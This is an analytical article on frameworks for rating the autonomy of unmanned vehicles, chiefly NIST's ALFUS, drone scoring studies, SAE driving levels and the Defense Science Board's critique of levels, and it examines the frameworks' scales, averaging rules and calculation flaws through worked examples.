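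The summary of ALFUS levels uses the inverse of the ratio in the explanation. It divides correct choices by possible ones, so the vehicle's chamber scores 0.25 instead of 4, and the most complex environments have the lowest values. With this version, an assessor can include a dead end in an average, because it scores 0 instead of infinity. But the two versions can rank environments differently. Suppose route A has one section with an original ratio of 1 and one with a ratio of 10, and route B has two sections with a ratio of 4. The averages are 5.5 for A and 4 for B, so A is more complex. With the inverted ratios, the averages are 0.55 for A and 0.25 for B, so B is more complex.

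ALFUS also rates how variable an environment is and how well a robot can observe it. Variability covers how fast conditions change, by how much, and whether the changes follow a pattern. Traffic often follows a daily pattern that a robot can learn, but changes in combat may be random. The robot can also cause changes itself, such as when its wheels raise dust that hides the road. The proposed scale for the rate of change is none, slow, medium or fast, but its specifics were still undefined. One assessor could therefore rate a tunnel that floods over six hours as slow, and another could rate it as medium.

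Observability depends on how many features of its surroundings a robot recognises, and how accurately. In the ALFUS summary, environments that are harder to understand get higher complexity levels. If engineers fit the tunnel vehicle with a better camera, it recognises more of the tunnel, so the tunnel's complexity rating should fall. The vehicle is then credited with working in an easier environment, even though the tunnel hasn't changed.

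### Does ALFUS describe the task?

ALFUS has metrics for missions and nine categories of environmental attributes, ranging from static terrain and weather to radio interference and enemy action, so Gyagenda and Roth's claim that it provides "neither task nor environment characterizations" is too strong as worded. Some of the attributes have draft scales with units. An assessor can describe terrain by its height from trough to peak and by the distance between peaks. The scale for obstacle density runs from fewer than 10 to 1,000 per square kilometre, and the scale for obstacle frequency runs from less than one every five minutes to as many as ten per second. For a vehicle that follows roads, participants at the 2003 meeting had already listed lane markings, oncoming traffic, bends, and snow or ice.

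The claim is much stronger if characterising a task means describing it precisely enough for two assessors to reach the same result. Huang and colleagues say that they had not developed quantifiable formulas for the environmental factors. They point out that soil type doesn't fully capture the soil's effect, because a small vehicle may cross clay easily until heavy rain makes even simple manoeuvres nearly impossible. An assessor would need a rule for combining soil with weather and vehicle type, and ALFUS doesn't supply one.

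Even the scales with units don't always measure the environment alone. If rubble lies every 10 metres along a tunnel, a vehicle at 1 metre per second meets an obstacle every 10 seconds, and a vehicle at half that speed meets one every 20 seconds. The obstacle frequency is therefore twice as high for the faster vehicle. Obstacle density doesn't depend on speed, but the draft describes it as the number of obstacles that a machine can "detect, track, and avoid", which still depends on the machine.

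The boundary between mission and environment is also unclear. In a search for survivors, rubble is part of the environment, but getting through it is part of the mission. Poor visibility can raise environmental complexity because the robot recognises fewer features. It can also raise mission complexity because the tasking metrics include uncertainty caused by surroundings that are hard to understand. One assessor might count poor visibility on both axes and another on only one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. The group considered merging the two axes but kept them separate because most members thought three axes represented autonomy best. It still had no guidelines for deciding which axis an issue belongs to.

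The group also disagreed about whether a mission's complexity depends on how much people help. Some members argued that a mission's demands are the same whoever performs it. Others replied that people and machines handle jobs differently, so the task decomposition might differ too. The answer affects the subtask counts. Handing part of the tunnel inspection to an operator would make the mission simpler on the second view but not on the first.

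A standard classification of missions would have settled many of these cases by example. Huang and colleagues describe a possible version in which people would collect typical scenarios, rate them on the three axes and store the results in a database. Someone facing a new situation could then look up a machine with matching capabilities. In 2007 this was still listed as future work. Without it, an assessor has no reference missions and can't check whether "high complexity" in a tunnel corresponds to "high complexity" in a forest.

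### The case for a generic framework

ALFUS was written long before Gyagenda and Roth made this criticism, but it contains a reply. Huang and colleagues present ALFUS as a generic framework that each programme has to fill in with its own terms, metrics and levels. This was the plan from the start. Participants at the 2003 meeting agreed that definitions for end users would be most useful if they were specific to a mission, and doubted whether one set could cover ground vehicles, aircraft and submarines. *Autonomy levels*, on the robotics teaching site roboticlab.eu, similarly describes ALFUS as a model for combining several test metrics and not as a test itself, but adds that some drawbacks still prevent its direct use.

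Huang's slides include a partly completed example. The mission requires a 90 per cent success rate, the terrain is field and sparse forest, the ground is grass and gravel, and the machine must handle communication dropouts of up to 20 seconds. A tester could check much of this. But the programme still has work to do, because the example gives the obstacle density as "N" per square kilometre and leaves the entry for traffic blank.

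This division of labour is reasonable for a single buyer. The city could define heavy rubble as more than 20 pieces per 10 metres, each at least 10 centimetres high, and give every supplier the same definition. It wouldn't matter to the city if a mining company used another threshold. The city could still use the ALFUS lists to find things it might otherwise forget to specify, such as radio dropouts or how much training its operators will have.

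The reply is much weaker when someone wants to compare machines from different programmes, which was one reason for having a common framework. Programmes can choose the number of levels as well as the thresholds. Huang and colleagues offer two sample scales of human independence, one with eight levels and one with eleven, and the lead contractor for Future Combat Systems proposed one with five. The third level from the bottom is "human directed" on the contractor's scale but teleoperation on the eleven-level one. Programmes may also decide how close to an even split between human and machine counts as "shared" control. Huang and colleagues concede that comparisons between programmes "might or might not be feasible".

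Using the framework to rate a machine on all its missions, in all the environments where it has to operate, could also require what Huang and colleagues call "an enormous amount of effort". If a supplier does this work for the buyer, it can choose scales that suit its own product. For example, it could define heavy rubble at a density that its vehicle handles easily, and then truthfully report that the vehicle can handle heavy rubble.

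Building a standard environment avoids some of the difficulty of describing one. NIST was already developing test arenas with adjustable difficulty for search-and-rescue robots. Two assessors who disagree about the solution ratio of a rubble pile can still send two robots through it and compare the results. The city could similarly have every supplier inspect the same 200 metres of tunnel. It would learn which vehicle does best there, but would still need a description of that stretch to judge whether the result applies to the rest of the network.

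## How ALFUS turns ratings into a score

An assessor who applies the ALFUS metrics to every part of a mission ends up with dozens of ratings. Most buyers and commanders want far fewer numbers, so NIST describes how to combine the ratings into one score for each of the three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence.

### Rating the parts and combining them

The assessor first chooses the metrics that matter for the mission and gives each one a weight. The assessor then breaks the mission into tasks, rates each lowest-level task on each metric, and combines the results level by level into a score for the mission. For the tunnel vehicle, the assessor would combine the ratings for "drive to the next crack" into a score for that task, then combine that score with the one for "photograph the crack" to score a 100-metre stretch. Combining the scores for all the stretches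 would give a score for the whole inspection.

NIST hasn't settled the last step, which is how to score a larger task made up of smaller ones. An assessor may take a weighted average of the smaller tasks' scores or rate the larger task directly, and the results can be very different. Suppose three vehicles search a flooded tunnel, and each small task (driving, photographing, sending messages) has a complexity of 3. The average is also 3. But the hardest part of the job may be coordinating the vehicles, so an assessor who rated the whole search directly might reasonably give it a 7.

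Averaging also makes the score depend on how finely an engineer divides each task. If a stretch of tunnel has one hard task rated 8 and one easy task rated 4, the average is 6. If another engineer splits the easy task into three, each rated 4, the average drops to 5, although the job is the same. Dividing the original task's weight among the three parts would keep the average at 6, but NIST requires every task to have a weight of one until guidelines exist.

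A similar problem arises when rating a machine on several missions. NIST leaves open whether a machine's level should be the weighted average of its levels on all the missions it performs. Under that rule, a vehicle that can do only a difficult inspection rated 8 would score 8. Adding the ability to do a simple delivery rated 4 would lower its score to 6 if the two missions had equal weight.

### The route-reconnaissance spreadsheet

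By 2005, NIST was building a spreadsheet to do these calculations. The 2007 framework document shows part of it for a military mission, the reconnaissance of a route. One of the lowest tasks is to move to a standoff position, a place from which the vehicle can observe while keeping its distance. The task has ratings of 6 and 8 on two metrics, with weights of 1 and 1.2, and NIST calculates its score as:

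$$\frac{6 \times 1 + 8 \times 1.2}{2} = 7.8$$

The spreadsheet then combines this score with those of neighbouring tasks in the same way, and continues until the mission has a score.

The calculation divides by the number of metrics (2), whereas a standard weighted average divides by the sum of the weights (2.2). The table compares both methods with a plain mean and a minimum, for these ratings and for a task with the top rating on both metrics.

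| Rule | Ratings of 6 and 8 | Ratings of 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's calculation | 7.8 | 11 |
| Standard weighted average | 7.09 | 10 |
| Plain mean | 7 | 10 |
| Minimum | 6 | 10 |

NIST's calculation can therefore give a score of 11 on a scale that ends at 10. It can also give a higher score when a low rating counts for more. If the assessor increases the weight of the lower-rated metric from 1 to 1.5, NIST's score rises from 7.8 to 9.3. The standard average falls from 7.09 to 6.89, as it should.

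The example also breaks NIST's rule that, for now, assessors should use only weights of 0 and 1, where 0 marks a metric as irrelevant. Following the rule would avoid a score of 11 but could cause a different error. If the second metric is irrelevant, the calculation becomes (6 × 1 + 8 × 0) / 2, or 3, half the rating on the only relevant metric. The assessor can avoid this error by leaving the irrelevant metric out of the count, but dividing by the sum of the weights gives 6 without that extra step.

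These mistakes are easy to fix, and NIST came close to doing so. It raised the question of whether the weights should add up to one, in which case the weighted sum would already be a standard average. Choosing the weights is harder. NIST lists several possibilities, including linear and logarithmic scales, a normal value that users can raise or lower by a percentage, and weights that an algorithm changes over time. It doesn't recommend one, so two assessors with the same ratings could report different scores.

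### When the lowest rating should decide

According to NIST, a weighted average gives an adequate indication of capability in many situations, but not when one ability depends on another. Its example is a machine whose perception may be too poor to support complex tactical behaviour. Suppose the tunnel vehicle scores 2 for perception and 8 for tactical behaviour. The average is 5, but a plan for avoiding deep water is useless to a vehicle that can't recognise water. NIST would use the lower score, 2. It also mentions using the maximum, but gives no example. The maximum might suit a vehicle that can find its position with either a laser scanner or a camera, since one good method is enough.

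Huang's slides compare three ways to combine the mission complexity metrics. The "serial" method adds the values and rescales the total to run from 0 to 10. It is simple, but Huang warns that the result can be misleading, since a level 7 might combine very high ratings with a very poor one for latency, the delay before a machine responds. The "parallel" method takes the lowest value. This assures a buyer that no metric falls below the stated level, but Huang considers it too restrictive and expensive for developers. The "hybrid" method sorts the metrics into four groups (observe, orient, decide and act), uses the serial method within each group, and then takes the lowest group score.

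Suppose a vehicle has two ratings in each group:

| Group | Ratings | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | 8 and 6 | 7 |
| Orient | 7 and 7 | 7 |
| Decide | 9 and 3 | 6 |
| Act | 8 and 8 | 8 |

The serial score is 7, the parallel score is 3 and the hybrid score is 6. The hybrid score still hides most of the weakness in decision-making, because the 3 is averaged with a 9 in the same group. This matters when one ability can't make up for the other. Fast planning can't make up for misjudging risk, for example, so those two metrics shouldn't share an average. Huang puts a question mark after the hybrid method and doesn't choose between the three in the slides.

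### The summary table

NIST summarises the three axes in a table of levels from 0 to 10 for readers who don't need the individual metrics. The version below shortens the descriptions.

| Levels | Mission | Environment | People's role and share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Teams of teams, all planning in real time | Most variable and risky, least margin for error | Almost none |
| 7 to 9 | Team missions, much real-time planning | Highly dynamic, complex, adversarial | Provide strategic goals; 6 to 35 per cent |
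| 4 to 6 | Tasks for one vehicle, limited real-time planning | Dynamic but simple | Approve decisions and provide tactical goals; 36 to 65 per cent |
| 1 to 3 | Tasks for a subsystem | Static and simple | Decide and provide waypoints; 66 to 95 per cent |
| 0 | Simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

The percentages are the share of time people spend interacting with the machine. Each of the three middle bands is 30 percentage points wide and covers three levels, but NIST doesn't say how to tell level 7 from level 8 or 9. The table has an empty column where users define their own levels.

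Small differences near the edge of a band therefore affect the level more than large differences inside it. If the operator of the tunnel vehicle interacts with it for 21 minutes of a one-hour inspection, the share is 35 per cent, which puts the vehicle in levels 7 to 9. One more minute moves it down to levels 4 to 6. Another 17 minutes, for a total of 39, leaves it in the same band, so a buyer would learn more from the number of minutes than from the level.

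Each row also combines several descriptions that may not all fit the same machine. Suppose the operator sets every waypoint for the tunnel vehicle, which matches levels 1 to 3, but spends only 6 minutes of the hour doing it, which matches levels 7 to 9. The table has no rule for which description takes priority, so two assessors could agree on all the facts and still give ratings six levels apart.

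### Adding up the three axes

NIST also considers whether a designer could trade one axis against another, and gives three combinations of scores that each add up to 15. NIST's example does not include the products and minimums shown in the table.

| Design | Mission | Environment | Independence | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |
| Second | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 80 | 2 |
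| Third | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 84 | 2 |

The designs have the same total score. But if the city's tunnel has an environmental complexity of 5, the third design can't work there, despite its better mission score. The second design can work there with little supervision, but only on very simple missions. NIST says it still had to investigate whether the total usefully indicates capability.

Multiplying the scores favours the balanced design. It also separates the washing machine, which scores 0 for mission, 0 for environment and 10 for independence, from a robot that scores 3, 3 and 4. Both have a sum of 10, but the washing machine's product is 0 and the robot's is 36. However, multiplying only makes sense if 0 is a true zero on each scale. If NIST had numbered the levels from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, the washing machine's product would be 11. The balanced design's product would be 33 per cent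 higher than the other design's instead of 56 per cent, even though neither design had changed.

An appendix to the NIST document describes a coarser method. Levels 1 to 3 on each axis count as one point, levels 4 to 6 as two and levels 7 to 9 as three, and the total gives an overall level from 0 to 9. NIST reserves level 10 as the ultimate goal for autonomy. All three designs in the table get level 6. But a machine with scores of 3, 6 and 6 gets level 5, and one with 4, 4 and 7 gets level 7, although both sets of scores also add up to 15. The method assumes that every step on all three axes is worth the same amount of capability, which NIST presents as a hypothesis.

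### Do the numbers mean anything?

Some ALFUS metrics are ordinary quantities, contrary to Gyagenda and Roth's objection that the metrics "lack quantitative interpretations" and so can't support mathematical analysis. The ratio of intervention time to mission time has a clear meaning and a true zero, so an assessor can say that 10 per cent is half of 20 per cent. The number of data channels and the share of a mission that a machine completes without a prewritten plan are also ordinary quantities.

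The objection is right for other metrics, such as workload rated low, medium or high. NIST has to turn these words into numbers before averaging them, and the framework doesn't determine which numbers to use. Even metrics that start as real quantities lose most of their meaning in the summary table, which puts 6 per cent and 35 per cent in the same band.

The objection is strongest against the combined scores. A score of 7.8 for moving to a standoff position has no unit, and NIST doesn't link it to anything a tester could observe, such as a failure rate. The objection is hard to reconcile with Gyagenda and Roth's own classification of the three-axis measure as a ratio scale. On a ratio scale, a machine that scored 8 would have twice the capability of one that scored 4, and the measure would support a good deal of mathematics. However, NIST's descriptions of the levels justify only ranking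 them.

The earlier example of two robots showed that relabelling the levels can reverse a ranking based on averages. The same can happen within a single ALFUS axis. Suppose vehicle A has a rating of 2 for collaboration and 9 for planning, and vehicle B has 5 for both. The averages are 5.5 and 5, so A is ahead. Now suppose the assessor decides that the upper levels differ by less than their numbers do, relabels level 9 as 7, and fits levels 6, 7 and 8 between 5 and 7. The levels stay in the same order, but A's average falls to 4.5, which puts B ahead.

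The framework document leaves open whether the steps between levels are equal. If the gaps were larger at high levels, A's lead would grow instead. Without measurements of the gaps, neither ranking has much support. Multiplying the ratings has the same weakness. The products are 18 for A and 25 for B, but if the top levels are far enough apart that level 9 should count as 13, A's product rises to 26, above B's.

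Some comparisons don't depend on the numbers used to label the levels. If one vehicle is rated 6 and 8 and another 5 and 7 on the same metrics, the first scores higher under every standard average with positive weights, however the assessor spaces the levels. Comparing vehicles by their lowest rating is also fairly robust. B's lowest rating is 5 and A's is 2, so B stays ahead under any relabelling that keeps the order and is the same for both metrics. But this comparison assumes that a 5 for planning and a 5 for collaboration are comparable, and ALFUS has no test for that.

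The spacing of the levels also matters for safety. NIST suggests that the risk of a mission might be proportional to the gap between the capability it requires and the capability the machine has. A vehicle rated 7 on a mission that requires 9 would then face the same risk as a vehicle rated 2 on a mission that requires 4. This holds only if the steps are equal at both ends of the scale. NIST reports no trial of this postulate, but one could be run by sending vehicles on missions with different gaps and recording how often they fail. If failures rose steadily with the gap, the levels would have the quantitative meaning that Gyagenda and Roth say is missing.

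### What NIST concedes

Many of these criticisms already appear in the NIST document as unfinished work. It describes choosing proper scales as "quite a challenge" and says that scales such as low, medium and high may need numbers before they can be used for evaluations or comparisons. It also calls for a systematic investigation of weights. Because formulas for environmental factors are missing, an assessor rating a muddy tunnel has to use judgement before calculating a score.

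Another open question is how much a score changes when the input data or environment changes slightly. An assessor could test this by recalculating the score with every rating one level higher, then with every rating one level lower. In the reconnaissance example, the standard average of 7.09 would range from 6.09 to 8.09. If two vehicles scored 7.1 and 7.5, a one-level difference in the assessor's judgement could reverse their order. NIST suggests that levels could include a statement of uncertainty, but its worked example gives a single number.

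The working group also hadn't decided whether a level describes a machine in general or at a particular moment. If the tunnel vehicle works alone for 50 minutes and its operator steers it for 10, interaction takes up 17 per cent of the hour, which puts the vehicle at levels 7 to 9. But during those 10 minutes, the vehicle's level is close to 0. The average would mislead a city that needs to know whether the operator can leave the site.

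### The defence of the upper layers

The working group never recommended a single overall score, which is its best defence. NIST says the three axes can be averaged but calls the result "probably an over-simplified index", and it greys that number out in its diagram of the framework to reflect the group's general consensus. The upper layers are for communication and for writing requirements, and the detailed metrics are for building and testing.

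The group had discussed this loss of information years earlier. NIST's *ALFUS Workshop #5 Notes and Discussions* (2004) records the concern that people might not be able to recover the individual values from a combined level. A level 7, for example, could come from two ratings of 7 or from a 4 and a 10. At the same workshop, the lead contractor's team for Future Combat Systems suggested expressing autonomy as a vector, a list of separate values for different aspects of a system.

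Another suggestion from the workshop was to hold one axis constant, for example by using the same test course, and compare vehicles on the other two. If the mission is also the same, only independence is left to compare, and an assessor can use intervention time without converting it into a level. This is probably the soundest way to compare machines with ALFUS, because nobody has to decide how much mission complexity is worth a given amount of independence.

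The defence works well against the complaint about a single index, but less well against the one about averaging. Each of the three axis scores is itself a weighted average of dissimilar ratings, so reporting them separately doesn't remove the problem. The framework is also meant for more than communication. *Characterizing Unmanned System Autonomy* (Huang, Pavek and colleagues, 2007) presents it as a way for practitioners to evaluate the performance of their robotic programmes. A rough number is good enough to start a conversation about requirements, but an evaluation that decides which supplier wins a contract needs a number that doesn't depend on arbitrary labels.

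### Seven drones with actual scores

In *Contextual Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Subterranean Environments*, Donald, Gavriel and colleagues (2023) applied a scoring system based on ALFUS to seven small drones. They regard ALFUS as strong in theory but unclear in practice, and point out that its environmental scale runs from "simple" to "extreme" without a precise definition of either term. They also wanted a consistent way to combine the scores of separate tasks.

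Their solution uses fuzzy logic, which allows a measurement to belong partly to two categories at once. One crash, for example, belongs to "low" with a strength of 0.2 and to "medium" with a strength of 0.5. The possible outputs run from "very bad", which counts as 0, to "very good", which counts as 1, in steps of 0.25. Suppose one rule says that a low number of crashes is good (0.75) and another says that a medium number is medium (0.5). The score is then:

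$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.2 + 0.5} = 0.57$$

This formula divides by the sum of the weights, so its score can't exceed the top of the scale, as a score from NIST's spreadsheet can. It also avoids jumps like the one between 35 and 36 per cent in the summary table, because a small change in a measurement only slightly changes how strongly it belongs to each category. The inputs have units (lux for light, square metres for the size of an opening) and the thresholds are published, so another laboratory could apply them to its own drones.

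Each ALFUS axis has its own set of rules for producing a score, and a final set combines the axes. Low mission and environmental complexity together give "very bad", and high complexity in both gives "very good". Donald and colleagues scored the drones on six indoor tests: flying through corridors, passing through doors and windows, taking off, landing, flying a figure of eight until the battery ran down, and inspecting a room. The overall score is the product of the equally weighted test scores, adjusted for the number of tests.

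| Drone, best first | Overall | Take-off | Landing | Corridors | Openings | Room | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.91 | – | – | – | – |
| C | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.0 | – | – |
| E | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.85 | – |
| A | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| G | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
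| D | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.97 | – | – | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The scores barely measure independence from people. Donald and colleagues lacked the data to rate human independence, so they set it to its lowest level, full teleoperation, in every test. A drone could therefore get a perfect autonomy score of 1.0 while counting as fully teleoperated. Under ALFUS, all seven drones had the lowest level of autonomy.

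The differences between the drones came mostly from how well they flew. The inputs include test conditions, such as light and obstructions, and results, such as crashes, speed and the share of the task completed. Including results makes the scores useful to someone choosing a drone for indoor work, although a more skilled pilot could presumably raise them. It also means the axes no longer measure only the difficulty of the mission and its surroundings, because a crash changes a drone's score even in the same corridor.

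Missing tests distort the overall ranking. Some drones were unavailable for some tests, in some cases because they were under repair, and Donald and colleagues calculated each drone's overall score from the tests it had completed. Endurance produced the lowest scores, and the top three drones, F, C and E, are the only three without an endurance score. If endurance were excluded, A's overall score would rise from 0.85 to 0.95, equal to F's.

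F came first based only on its take-off and landing scores. A and G both scored 1.0 on those two tests, higher than F's 0.99 and 0.91, but they also had to complete the four tests that F missed, and they finished fourth and sixth.

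## Ten frameworks applied to the same six aircraft

Clothier, Williams and Perez applied ten frameworks to the same six unmanned aircraft to see whether the results would differ. Their paper, *A Review of the Concept of Autonomy*, deals with safety rules for civil drones and appeared in the Australian Computer Society's *Proceedings of the Australian System Safety Conference 2013* (2014). Gaps in a framework matter a great deal to a regulator, who has to classify every aircraft that someone wants to fly, including designs that the framework's inventor never considered.

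Gyagenda and Roth summarise the results:

| Result | Number of frameworks |
|---|---|
| Could not classify at least one aircraft | 6 |
| Classified all six, but with some ambiguity | 3 |
| Classified all six without ambiguity | 1 |

Even the one unambiguous framework did not distinguish between an aircraft that could work unsupervised, one that worked under supervision and one that a pilot flew remotely. This is a bad result for a measure of autonomy, but not very surprising. A framework with a single class, "aircraft", would classify all six unambiguously but give a regulator no useful information. Adding classes makes a framework more informative but also creates more boundaries where an aircraft could fall on either side.

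Gyagenda and Roth name three of the ten frameworks: ALFUS, a chart from the US Air Force, and Kendoul's ATRA, which combines autonomy levels with ratings of how mature each technology is. They don't say which framework gave the unambiguous results.

### The Air Force's ladder of abilities

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory published the Autonomous Control Level chart in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002). According to *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), radio-controlled aircraft are at level 0, and each higher level adds to the functions required by the levels below it. At level 1, an aircraft carries out a pre-planned mission on its own. At level 2, it can switch between several prepared plans as its situation changes. Levels 6 to 9 involve coordination and cooperation between aircraft.

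Summaries of the chart disagree about how many levels it has. *Current Advancements* counts nine but numbers them 0 to 9, which would be ten. Gyagenda and Roth count eleven but number them 0 to 11, which would be twelve. Their error doesn't affect their argument, but it is a reason for some caution about the rest of their summary, including the results of the ten-framework test.

A cumulative ladder works well when each ability depends on the one before. For example, an aircraft can't switch between plans unless it can carry out a plan. But an aircraft can cooperate without being able to switch plans. A survey drone might follow one fixed plan while exchanging positions with other drones and adjusting its speed to keep clear of them. An assessor could put it at level 1, because it can't switch plans, or at level 6, because it coordinates with others. If five abilities could occur in any combination,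 there would be 32 possible combinations but only six rungs, including one for an aircraft with none of the abilities, so 26 combinations would have no proper place.

The chart also rates several things at once. Gyagenda and Roth list perception, analysis, decision-making and capability, which follow the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model of decision-making. An aircraft might be at level 5 for perception and level 2 for decision-making. To give it a single level, an assessor needs a rule, such as taking the lowest value, and faces the same difficulties as in combining ALFUS ratings.

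ALFUS counts collaboration towards the complexity of the mission, but on Clough's chart it raises the level of the aircraft. A drone that maps a collapsed mine alone therefore can't show the cooperation that the chart's upper levels require, however well it copes with the mine. The chart also doesn't rate the difficulty of the mission separately, so the drone gets no credit for working in a mine. The two frameworks are not entirely independent, since NIST lists Clough among the contributors to ALFUS.

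### Driving levels and the role of the driver

The best-known autonomy scale is SAE International's six levels of driving automation, from its standard J3016. The SAE levels divide the work between a car and its driver, whereas Clough's chart ranks what an aircraft can do. The table uses the names in *Infrastructural Requirements and Regulatory Challenges of a Sustainable Urban Air Mobility Ecosystem* (2023).

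| Level | Name | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drive, with help with either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watch the road while the system steers and controls speed |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | High automation | Nothing, within the conditions the system is built for |
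| 5 | Full automation | Nothing, wherever a person could drive |

The manufacturer assigns the level according to the role it intends for the driver. A car that is meant to prompt the driver to take over in heavy rain but often fails to is still a level 3 car, though a dangerous one. Gyagenda and Roth correctly object that the levels don't distinguish better cars from worse ones at the same level, or show how well a car performs in a particular setting. For example, one level 4 car might be limited to a few dry suburban streets, while another might cover a whole city in winter.

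But a driver can learn from the levels whether it is safe to look away from the road, which a single average of driving performance could not show. The levels are closer to a statement of responsibilities than to a measurement. A buyer who treats level 4 as a better score than level 3 can be misled, because a very good level 3 system on motorways may be more useful than a level 4 shuttle that runs round a car park.

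Other industries have borrowed the scale. The 2023 paper on urban air mobility describes a version for drones by the consultancy Drone Industry Insights, also with levels 0 to 5. RoboticLab's teaching page *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* defines level 5 as a drone that controls itself in any situation and says that no such drone exists yet. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) warns that levels from other kinds of transport, such as cars, do not transfer directly to vessels because conditions at sea are so different. The work is also divided differently, since a car has one driver while a ship's crew may split navigation, lookout and engine control among several people. Automation could replace one of them without affecting the others.

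### What six aircraft can show

A framework has a gap if even one aircraft doesn't fit it, so the test by Clothier and colleagues is good evidence against any claim that the six failing frameworks cover all unmanned aircraft. *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) makes the more modest point that many frameworks apply only partially, in special cases, which is about as much as the result supports.

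The totals don't show how many individual classifications failed. Applying ten frameworks to six aircraft gives 60 classifications. Six frameworks failed on at least one aircraft each, so between 6 and 36 classifications failed, or 10 to 60 per cent. The totals also don't distinguish faults in a framework from missing information about an aircraft. An assessor who doesn't know how often a drone's pilot intervenes can't rate its human independence in ALFUS, but a test flight could provide that figure. If a framework has no class for a drone whose abilities are fully known, the framework itself has to be changed.

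Success with six aircraft is weak evidence that a framework would work for others. If a framework fails on a share $p$ of all designs, and the six aircraft are a random sample, the probability that it classifies all six is:

$$(1 - p)^6$$

This falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.39, so a framework that fails on more than a third of designs could still pass. Researchers also rarely choose aircraft at random, and results from six aircraft are weak evidence about ground robots or submarines.

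A test of this kind would be more informative if several assessors classified the aircraft separately, because two people may each be sure of a different answer. The percentage of aircraft on which they agree can mislead when most aircraft belong to one class. Suppose two assessors each label one of the six aircraft "autonomous" and the other five "not autonomous", but choose different ones. They agree on four of the six, or 67 per cent, which looks fairly good. If each had picked the autonomous aircraft at random, they would have agreed on 72 per cent on average.

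Neither a clear classification nor agreement between assessors shows that a higher level is safer or more useful. Whether it is may be the most important question for a safety regulator, and probably is. A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Risk-management of UAS robust autonomy for integration into civil aviation safety frameworks*, proposes a way to assess risk directly. It defines robust autonomy as the ability to continue or abort an operation in abnormal conditions without falling below a minimum level of safety. The assessment covers faults in the aircraft's sensors, actuators and communication link, changes in how it flies, and other aircraft nearby. It combines the probability of each outcome with a loss function, which measures how bad that outcome would be.

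Suppose the radio link fails on one flight in 1,000, and a crash would cost £1 million. Drone A lands safely after 99 per cent of link failures and drone B after 90 per cent. The expected loss from link failures is £10 per flight for A (0.001 × 0.01 × £1 million) and £100 for B. A regulator who cares about this risk should prefer A, even if B has more elaborate planning software and a higher level on Clough's chart. The probabilities are hard to estimate, because serious faults are rare and an assessor may not think of all of them. But test flights can prove these estimates wrong, which is rarely true of a level.

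### Twenty frameworks and their criteria

A framework can only separate aircraft by the qualities it includes, and these vary widely between frameworks. Insaurralde and Lane's 2012 review covered twenty frameworks. According to Gyagenda and Roth, these most often studied a system's capabilities, followed by its mission, its interaction with people, and its environment. Only five of the twenty considered the environment, the mission and the system's own autonomy together.

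Designers of frameworks that rate capabilities also have to choose which ones to count. The most common in the review were problem-solving, motion control, perception, communication, acquisition and self-preservation. Including self-preservation, for example, could change a ranking, because a drone that turns back when its battery runs low gets credit for it, while a cheap drone that its owner expects to lose may not need the ability.

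Five frameworks combine all three perspectives, which Gyagenda and Roth take as a sign that their choice of characteristics has merit. This is weak support because frameworks often borrow from earlier ones, as the overlap between Clough's work and ALFUS shows, so the five similar choices may not be independent. The popularity of a criterion also doesn't show that it predicts how a robot will perform.

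*Metric assessment of autonomous capabilities in unmanned maritime vehicles* (2013) later compared frameworks from several fields and presented the results as groundwork for defining measures for vessels. So researchers were still working out what to measure at sea more than ten years after Clough's chart.

### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) went further and rejected levels altogether. The board advises the US Secretary of Defense, but its reports don't represent official policy. Its task force reviewed many Department of Defense-funded studies of levels of autonomy and concluded that they were "not particularly helpful" to people designing autonomous systems, and even counter-productive.

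The task force mainly objected that levels draw attention to the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. It also said that levels mislead people into thinking that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps and that engineers can design a type of vehicle to operate at one level for an entire mission.

These complaints don't apply equally to every scale. Clough's chart is mostly about the aircraft, but the human independence axis of ALFUS is about the operator's part in the work. A numbered scale also doesn't have to imply that intelligence comes in steps, since it can divide a continuous range into bands, as exam grades do. The complaint about whole missions is harder to answer, because the same aircraft may need a pilot to identify a target and then land itself ten minutes later.

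Instead of levels, the task force proposed a framework with three facets: cognitive echelon, mission timelines, and the trade-offs in a system of people and machines. Designers assign each cognitive function to the computer or a person, and the assignment can vary with the mission phase and the echelon, or level of command. The table shows how the framework might apply to the tunnel vehicle.

| Phase | Vehicle | Operator in the van | City engineer |
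|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the start | Avoids debris | Approves the route | Chooses the tunnel |
| Inspect the wall | Finds and photographs cracks | Answers requests for help | Decides which cracks need repair |
| Water rises | Turns back at once | Can order it to continue | Decides whether to cancel |

The last row also involves a trade-off, because a vehicle that turns back without asking is less likely to be flooded but will sometimes abandon an inspection it could have finished. With the table, the city has to make that choice, which a level of autonomy would not show.

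The task force wanted its framework to guide evaluation as well as design. A tester could check each cell, for instance by raising the water and seeing whether the vehicle turns back. But the framework doesn't produce a score, so testers can't use it to rank two vehicles unless someone decides how much each cell matters. The evaluation also depends on the city having identified the right phases.

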